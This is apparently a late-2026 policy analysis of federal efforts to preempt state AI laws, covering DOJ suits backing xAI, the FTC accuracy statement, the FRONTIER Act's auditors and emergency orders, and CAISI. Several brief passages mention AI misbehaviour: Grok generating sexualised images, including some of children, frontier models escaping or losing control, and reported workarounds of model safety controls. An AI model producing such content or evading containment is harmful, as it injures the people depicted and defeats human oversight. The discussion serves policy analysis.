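The AI Litigation Task Force exists only to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing mainly that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. Both arguments are weak, because the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on California's pork law made the commerce argument much harder to win, and there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with.

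In Colorado the department argued instead that a state law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9, 2026, to block the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. The law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. The department argued that a company could do so only by treating people differently because of their race or sex. It also objected that the law exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

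The first of these arguments faces a serious objection. Federal employment law has covered unintentional discrimination since 1971, and the Supreme Court has not held that unconstitutional. A company can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race, for instance by dropping a poor predictor from its model. The exemption for diversity was more vulnerable because the Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

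No judge has decided either question. On the day the department intervened, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined it and xAI in asking the court to pause the case while the legislature reconsidered the law. In the motion, quoted by StateScoop, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the law or any replacement until his office had finished writing rules. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on the injunction xAI planned to request. In May the governor signed the narrower replacement.

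WLF calls this the task force's first victory and says that the court "fully blocked" enforcement, which is too strong because the state had agreed to the pause. Colorado officials had doubted the law for two years, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already sceptical of it. The intervention probably sped up a retreat that had already begun. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that in October enforcement was still suspended and xAI's suit was still pending, though the new law was due to take effect in January 2027.

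Minnesota instead defended its law. In May 2026 it voted almost unanimously to ban "nudification" tools, which make realistic nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July, days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI in August. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department cited the executive order, warned that excessive state measures could harm national security, and objected that the ban would cover a fake image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. The state responded by pointing to xAI's record. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had estimated that xAI's chatbot, Grok, made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

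On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did so mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the ban became law. He also found no irreparable harm to xAI, but did not consider whether the ban violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day.

The department therefore had no ruling in favour of its position by late 2026. According to WLF, this is because a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and the plaintiff has to prove that the law is invalid, which can take years. It adds that the department would find it harder to sue without a private plaintiff such as xAI.

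The two cases also raise the question of capture, because the federal government sided with the same company in both. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and Carpenter and Moss count campaign contributions among the routes to capture. But the administration had opposed diversity programmes across the government, so it had its own reasons to attack Colorado's law. The administration's own policies do less to explain the Minnesota case. ABC News reported that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers, and the ban on nudification tools looks like such a law.

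### The Commerce Department's list and the money

The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. The second category could include the frontier laws, which consist largely of disclosure requirements.

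The list would have no legal force. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that a state law stays enforceable until the Justice Department sues and a court blocks it, and advises companies to keep complying. But under the order, states on the list were to lose their share of certain broadband funds, and publishing the list would start the FCC's 90-day period.

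The broadband funds at issue were "non-deployment" funds, the part of the BEAD budget not needed to build networks. They came to roughly $20 billion after the administration cut construction costs. The legal theory is that the federal government may attach conditions to its grants and that a state that doesn't accept them can refuse the money.

The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to states to be clear when a state accepts the money, related to the purpose of the grant, and not coercive. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD in 2021. The order requires the department to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband networks, which is meant to address this problem, but the connection is thin. Cruz had asked Congress to tie broadband money to state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove his proposal. Courts are more sceptical when a president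 orders something that Congress has declined to enact.

The order also told every agency to consider conditions on its discretionary grants, which could reach much further. A state with an AI law the administration objected to might have to sign a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted. The law would then go unenforced without being preempted, and the public might barely notice. ABC News reported that as of June 2026 the White House had given no sign of withholding money from any state. The threat weakens as the list is delayed.

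### The FCC

Before the order, the FCC had asked for comments, in two proceedings about removing barriers to building networks, on whether to preempt state AI laws. Section 253 of the Communications Act forbids states to prevent companies from offering communications services, and the FCC's theory was that state AI laws might do so. EPIC (2026) and two other groups replied that Congress had given the agency no authority over state AI laws.

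The order's own FCC proceeding would have been more ambitious, since it could have led to a federal disclosure standard for AI models that displaced state ones. The same objection applies more strongly here, because an AI model is not a communications service and *Mozilla v. FCC* held that the agency cannot preempt state rules on a subject it has no power to regulate. The FCC might be able to preempt a narrow state law, such as one that stopped a phone company from using AI to manage its network, but it could not preempt California's rules on catastrophic risk.

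### The FTC's theory of truthful outputs

The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Only Republicans took part because Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the statement's four-step reasoning.

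1. AI companies tell users, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the users' own objectives.
2. A company that quietly steers answers towards some other objective, such as an ideological one, is deceiving its users.
3. If a state law forces a company to do this, it requires what federal law forbids and is preempted to that extent.
4. A company cannot defend itself by saying that it was obeying the state law.

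The FTC's main example is Colorado. The agency argues that even the state's revised law could make developers liable when their customers discriminate, so developers might distort their models' outputs to protect themselves.

The weakness is in the third step. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its model is designed to do. A company could then obey both laws by adjusting its model and disclosing the change, so the laws would not conflict. The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption and argue that Colorado's law makes hidden steering more likely, but that is the kind of preemption judges dispute most. It is also unclear what a "truthful output" is when a model ranks job applicants, since a ranking is a prediction, not a fact.

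Under *Wyeth v. Levine* and the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against deference to agencies, a court would not have to give the statement much weight. EPIC told the FTC in July that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

Arnold & Porter expects AI companies to object as well, arguing that the statement does not define "accuracy" or "ideological objectives" and that punishing a company for the slant of its model's answers may violate the First Amendment. A policy meant to free companies from state rules could therefore subject them to a vaguer federal rule.

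### Pressure without preemption

The order may have had more effect through pressure than through law. Colorado is the clearest case, subject to the reservations above. Axios also reported that the White House had been calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, and described the approach as "whack-a-mole". Such pressure produces no ruling that anyone could appeal. It is most likely to work in states governed by the president's party, or where lawmakers already had doubts.

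Elsewhere the order has had little visible effect. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored the state's frontier AI law, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". In October Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, Mills reports. In December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, concluded that state AI regulation had expanded during the year with bipartisan support (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Many legislators have moved from broad bills to narrower ones since 2024, but governors' objections had started that shift before Trump signed the order.

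### The administration's case for one standard

The order gives several reasons for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. It says that fifty sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that state laws reach beyond state borders. The last reason is that the country is competing with its adversaries for leadership in AI, so a state rule that slows American companies does national harm that no single state has to consider. This argument is the most persuasive, because security and foreign affairs are federal responsibilities. It is a good reason for Congress to write rules for the most capable models, but a weaker reason for having no rules.

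On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its four-page National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which recommends that Congress preempt state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI. States would not be allowed to regulate the development of AI models or punish developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. They would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. The order had also ruled out preempting state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

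Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticises the framework's wording. "Undue burden" comes from the case law on interstate commerce, where judges weigh the burden on trade against the benefits to the state, but the framework would count only the burden on AI. It is also unclear what "generally applicable" would mean. Some states require employers to audit automated hiring tools for bias. The duty not to discriminate is general, but the audit rule applies only to software, so a court could rule either way on whether such a law is generally applicable.

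A more practical problem is that companies can take contradictory positions on whether existing law covers AI. In legislatures they say that it does. When injured people sue under existing law, according to Just Security, chatbot developers reply that a chatbot is not a product and that they owe its users no duty of care. If courts accepted that reply after Congress had barred AI-specific laws, nobody could hold the companies responsible under either kind of law. Supporters of the framework can answer that courts have often adapted old liability rules to new products, but the outcome of the chatbot cases is uncertain.

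The framework offers little in return for the state laws it would block. According to Just Security, it would impose duties on developers only in the area of child safety, and it proposes no safety testing of frontier models before release. The moratorium failed because it offered even less in return.

State officials have themselves asked for federal rules. On September 24, 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately establish a comprehensive framework for AI development (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). Five days later, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) quoted the US attorney general as saying of such laws, "We don't need it." Blanche argued that existing law was enough. In November his department created a separate task force to coordinate its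 criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

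## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The 2025 moratorium and the White House's 2026 framework would have taken power from the states and put little in its place. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed that Congress turn much of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers into national law. In return, the states would give up some of their power over AI companies. The terms changed twice in the next six months, and the latest version, which Trahan released after the midterm elections, would let states keep stricter rules.

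### The June discussion draft

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, moved her to join him.

Their first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The frontier title copied the state laws' main thresholds, including the $500 million in yearly revenue that makes a developer "large". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), such a developer would have had to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, and submit to outside audits. The draft also protected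 whistleblowers.

It would have given a firmer legal footing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI would have tested American and foreign systems, tracked progress in AI, developed voluntary guidelines and analysed the outside auditors' reports. Its purposes also included speeding up the secure adoption of AI. One office may struggle to both promote a technology and check it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a separate Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law cleared the House Science Committee on June 25.

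The draft is dated June 2, the day OpenAI published its own proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the company's plan "reverse federalism": Congress would adopt the three state laws and then preempt the states. OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. The resemblance shows that a leading AI company liked this kind of bargain. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because Obernolte had wanted preemption for months, and a proposal published the same day cannot have shaped the draft. Earlier private conversations could have influenced it, but no evidence of that has emerged.

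### What "specifically regulating" would have meant

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that this could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that AI safety groups expected the ban to reach further in practice than its supporters suggested.

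But a state can often control how a company makes a product by regulating its sale. Suppose a state banned the release of any chatbot whose developer had not tested it for a tendency to encourage self-harm. The law would seem to regulate what companies may offer the public, but it would also require them to include that test in development.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar law in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law bars states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and it allows a pig that cannot walk to be slaughtered for food if it passes a federal inspection. California required slaughterhouses to kill such animals immediately and humanely, and banned the sale of their meat for human consumption. The state argued that the sales ban regulated what people could sell, not how slaughterhouses operated. The Court unanimously disagreed,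 and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that accepting this argument would let states impose any rule they liked on slaughterhouses by framing it as a sales ban, which would "make a mockery" of the preemption clause.

An AI company could use the same reasoning against the chatbot law. If a condition on sale counts as regulation of production, a ban on state laws about model development would also cover many state laws about which models may go on the market.

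States would have two good replies. The bill uses the word "specifically", which the federal meat statute does not, and this suggests that it preempts only state laws aimed at development, not laws that merely affect it. The Court also distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, because those bans kept a kind of meat out of slaughterhouses and did not tell them how to handle it. By that logic, Minnesota could ban nudification tools without regulating how anyone develops a model.

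Many laws would fall between these examples. A company might meet a duty to stop a chatbot from discussing suicide with a child by adding a filter, which doesn't involve training the model. If filters proved inadequate, it might have to retrain the model, and would then argue that the state was regulating development. Courts might well adopt the broad reading, because the presumption against preemption may not apply when Congress has written an express clause. They would have had to settle the question one law at a time, probably for most of the three years.

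### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a rewritten bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves out the June draft's titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. FRONTIER stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

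| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register with the Commerce Department; report every three months on risks from internal use |
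| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test is a sensible change because a young company can train a very capable model long before it has $500 million in yearly sales. The June draft would have put such a company in the lighter tier.

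A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. California has no such power, so xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a bare document. The audit would check whether a company follows its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. For instance, a 1% chance of an accident costing $500 billion is an expected loss of $5 billion, so the model would pass if its expected benefits exceeded that. The test does not depend on whether the people who benefit are the people at risk, and it gives companies a reason to overestimate benefits.

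The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, which California's law may not have covered. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could dispute which of its 80 or so testing incidents qualified. The bill requires safety frameworks to cover protecting a model from theft, but not preventing the model from escaping. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted to add containment rules after the attack, and pressed for a committee vote on the bill in September (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

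Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, as in California, but every day counts as a new violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million.

### How an IVO would work

An IVO is a private body that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The process would run as follows.

1. An applicant gives the Under Secretary its methods, its staff's qualifications and evidence that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding the plan adequate.
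2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to records, staff and systems.
3. The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company has no chance to soften the findings first.
4. If the report recommends changes, the company has 14 days to say what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
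5. The company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the full report.

The July text does not require the company to make the recommended changes, so a company that answered on time but declined to act would face no penalty under this part of the bill. Its refusal would be on record and could lead to an emergency order if the danger were great enough, but the text provides no remedy between a recommendation and an order to stop.

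### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, without warning the company if the danger left no time. It would last at most 45 days, ending sooner if the Secretary issued a final order or a week passed after the Secretary ruled on a hearing the company had requested. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

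This power would work more like the permit that let California stop Cruise's driverless cars within weeks than like NHTSA's slower fines.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The commentary for the Institute for Law & AI had objected to the government acting against a company without due process, using legal powers not designed for frontier AI. The clause would end that practice. But if a Secretary were too close to the industry and refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model because of such a risk.

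### Section 9: what the states would lose

Section 9 drops the phrase "specifically regulating". It instead bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

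States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. This preemption is far narrower than the moratorium and narrower than the June draft's. The June bar would have lasted three years, but section 9 has no expiry date.

One problem with the wording is that "new" is ambiguous. It could mean obligations that developers did not have before states began writing frontier AI laws, in which case the bill would displace California's SB 53 and its counterparts. It could also mean obligations that a state adds after the federal act, in which case those laws would stay in force. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill would displace, according to a LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, but judges who follow the text might not give the summary much weight.

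Section 9 also covers more companies than the federal duties do, because it protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, while only large frontier developers would need a safety framework. For example, California now requires a safety framework from a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development in three years. That company would fall short of the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold, so the federal framework duty would not apply, and California could no longer enforce its own.

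Injury suits against developers would probably survive, because they rest on general law. But the savings language applies only to "this section", so a developer could still argue that a jury's verdict conflicts with a federal decision made under another section, such as the approval of its safety framework. Honda won with a similar argument in *Geier*. Geier lost even though the car safety statute had a clause preserving liability, and the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

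### The November revision

On November 19, 2026, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan's office released a summary of what it called her updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow. Targeted News Service carries the release. The revision makes three large changes:

- The federal rules become a floor, so states may be stricter.
- The government, not the company, assigns the evaluator.
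- The government can issue corrective orders, which fill the gap between an IVO's recommendation and an emergency suspension.

A federal floor would largely remove the need to define "specifically regulating" or "new," because a state law would no longer be unlawful merely for going beyond the federal one. A court could still find a conflict if a state law made it impossible to obey the federal one.

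Much depends on the version, as three state laws show: California's existing law on training-data disclosure, a new state law requiring frontier developers to pass a stricter safety audit than the federal one, and a state law requiring chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children.

| State law | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data disclosure | Probably blocked for three years, since it is aimed at how companies develop models | Probably survives, because it is not about catastrophic risk | Survives |
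| Stricter safety audit | Probably blocked for three years | Blocked permanently | Survives |
| Chatbot rules for children | Probably survives, unless a court treats it as a rule on development | Survives, under an express exception for minors | Survives |

Whether California's training-data law survives depends on Section 9 of the July bill, which covers disclosures about a model's training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. The law mainly helps people find out whether a company used copyrighted or personal material. If the state added a question about whether the data included instructions for making pathogens, that part would probably be preempted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that even the June draft would leave California's laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography in place.

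The July bill would therefore have been better than the June draft for a state worried about children or copyright, but worse for a state worried about catastrophic risk. The states' power over catastrophic risk would have depended entirely on one federal office doing its job.

### The clauses that bear on capture

Under the July bill, a very large developer chooses and pays its own IVO. An IVO known for being strict may lose customers, and because only a handful of companies would be large enough to need one, losing a single customer could be ruinous. Illinois's audits have the same weakness.

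The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules, and must revoke an IVO's licence if it loses its independence or if the models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected. In the second case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and the company ignored its advice, so it has a strong reason to put any problems it finds in writing. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

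The text is weaker on IVOs' conflicts of interest. For the yearly audits, it bars auditors and the companies they audit from having a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves such matters to regulations, which a later Under Secretary could relax. No clause requires a company to change its IVO after a set number of years, or stops an IVO's staff from going to work for the companies they assessed.

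The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed the government's rules would be immune even then. The bill takes its definition of misconduct from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other products in a health emergency. The case for immunity is reasonable, because without it few firms might risk assessing a technology that could kill thousands of people. But a lenient IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence, and the office that granted the licence would make that decision.

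GAO would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and whether they are independent of the AI industry. GAO is Congress's auditor, so neither the companies nor the Commerce Department controls its findings. The annual schedule is useful because usually no one examines a captured agency until there is a scandal. But GAO can only recommend changes, and its first report, due a year after enactment, might come before any IVO had done much work.

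State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and IVO assessments, and could sue in federal court for the same penalties as the Justice Department. This would let officials in all fifty states see what the federal office knows, and it is probably the strongest safeguard in the July bill. However, a state could not sue a company while the Justice Department had a case against it for the same violation, and a new federal case would halt a state case already under way. A binding federal resolution would also end the state's case, so a lenient federal settlement could shut the states out.

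Three less noticed clauses also favour companies.

- The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for coverage but never lower them. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider gains in computing efficiency, which let companies build equally capable models with less computing power. Such gains are a reason to lower the threshold, and the bill does not permit that.
- The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for customers. There is no deadline for doing so. An Under Secretary who licensed nobody would postpone the most demanding part of the law indefinitely.
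- The Under Secretary alone decides whether a company has redacted too much from a published assessment. The assessments are also exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests.

The bill gives little detail about the office that would implement it. A second LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill never mentions CAISI and gives the new Under Secretary nearly all of the role CAISI was expected to have. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, with no mention of Senate confirmation. The bill authorises no general budget. Large developers would pay fees, but only enough to run the registration system. This funding model avoids the OCC's dependence on the companies it regulates, but it risks the understaffing that let NHTSA miss the GM ignition switch defect.

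Political control may matter as much as industry influence. ABC News said in November that staff at the existing AI centre were reporting to the White House. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, issue or refuse an emergency order regardless of the Under Secretary's advice.

### The case for the bills, and the case against

The sponsors want one national framework for a product that companies offer in every state. They can claim that their bill would require more of companies than the laws it would displace. No state yet licenses evaluators, writes minimum standards for frontier developers' safety frameworks, or has an emergency power designed for a dangerous model. A single federal office might also attract specialists whom state governments could not hire.

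Several groups that disliked the June draft responded more favourably to the July bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still asked for changes (Capitol Releases). Purser singled out its narrower preemption and its auditing rules. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June version, endorsed the new one, and Trahan said that criticism like theirs had improved it, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed a competitive market for it. Competition could encourage better testing methods, but it could also reward leniency as long as the developers are the customers.

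Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state while the draft was under discussion. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group still objects to preemption in the July bill and adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

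The second complaint needs qualifying, because the July bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill dropped the June draft's protection against retaliation, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger. State whistleblower laws would probably survive, since section 9 covers disclosures by developers and not by their employees. But the bill would give employees in states without such laws no protection against retaliation. That is a serious gap, because the Firestone and GM cases show how long a company can keep a defect secret.

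The critics' broader argument depends on whether the federal office works. If it did, companies would face more scrutiny than any state now applies, but if it failed, the July bill would stop states from stepping in, and people would discover the failure only after a catastrophe. Supporters of the July text have not explained why states should lose the power to demand a stricter audit when one audit could satisfy both governments. Uniformity is a weak reason because the existing state laws hardly conflict with one another.

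The November revision meets most of these objections but gives up the bargain that brought Obernolte in. Companies would still have the federal duties, but not the single rulebook they had accepted them in exchange for.

### Prospects after the midterm elections

H.R. 9925 went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee. It was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Two rival proposals had appeared by autumn, an outline of a SAFE AI Act and a Senate draft that the press reported in September. The House bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

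Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. They will then decide what Energy and Commerce, where Trahan sits, considers. In June she needed a Republican partner more than he needed her, but now he needs her more. The revision probably reflects this change, since many more Democrats could support a bill that sets a floor and has the government assign evaluators.

Even with a Democratic majority, the bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and, if Trump vetoed it, two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The White House's March framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which the November version would not do. The US attorney general has said that no new AI laws are needed. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork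 of state laws.

The two sides could still compromise. Republicans might accept stricter federal duties in exchange for limited preemption, as they did in July, and Democrats might accept a ceiling that expires after a few years, as Trahan did in June. Meanwhile, states have little reason to wait for Congress. New York's frontier law takes effect in January 2027, the month the new Congress begins.

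## The Commerce Department as AI regulator, and industry influence on it

Obernolte and Trahan's bills would give the main federal power over frontier AI to the Commerce Department, whose mission is to promote American business. The department already runs a small centre that tests AI models, and in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models, using a law written to control exports. Its conduct in both roles gives some idea of how it would use new powers and who would influence it.

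### The testing centre

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Other leading laboratories joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the two original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

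Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office but kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie writes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that later opposed preemption, saw this as continuing the institute's core mission. In autumn 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his preferred term for AI. Most documents from 2026 use the name CAISI.

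NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The centre tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and works to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The first focus area in a March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) was spreading AI use through the American economy. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely for that reason.

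CAISI cannot require a test, delay a release or fine anyone, and a company that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. Companies therefore have little to gain by capturing it today. They would gain much more from influencing the office that the July FRONTIER Act would create, because it could license evaluators and write minimum safety requirements.

The centre has a small budget. ABC News puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. Obernolte has said it probably needs close to $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told him in January 2026 that it could use more resources (FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). OpenAI has also asked for more funding for the centre. A company may want its tester to be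 better funded because it wants a competent regulator, or because it wants one strong enough to justify displacing the states.

CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the department hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

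In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about this on June 26. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents open publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge. In a later exception, NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The public can therefore see how the government rates a new Chinese model but not how it rates the newest American ones.

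Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The companies might benefit from muted findings, but no evidence has emerged that they asked for them.

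### The June 12 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary process for reviewing the most capable models before release. Ten days later, Lutnick signed a letter imposing binding restrictions on Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Checking every user's nationality would have been hard, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

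Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the probable legal basis. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but had never used one so broadly. It did not publish the letter or its reasons for sending it. Anthropic said that the government was worried about reported ways to get round the models' safety controls, and that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other companies' models.

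The Commerce Department first let Anthropic supply selected trusted partners. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that the department lifted the export controls on June 30. Access returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

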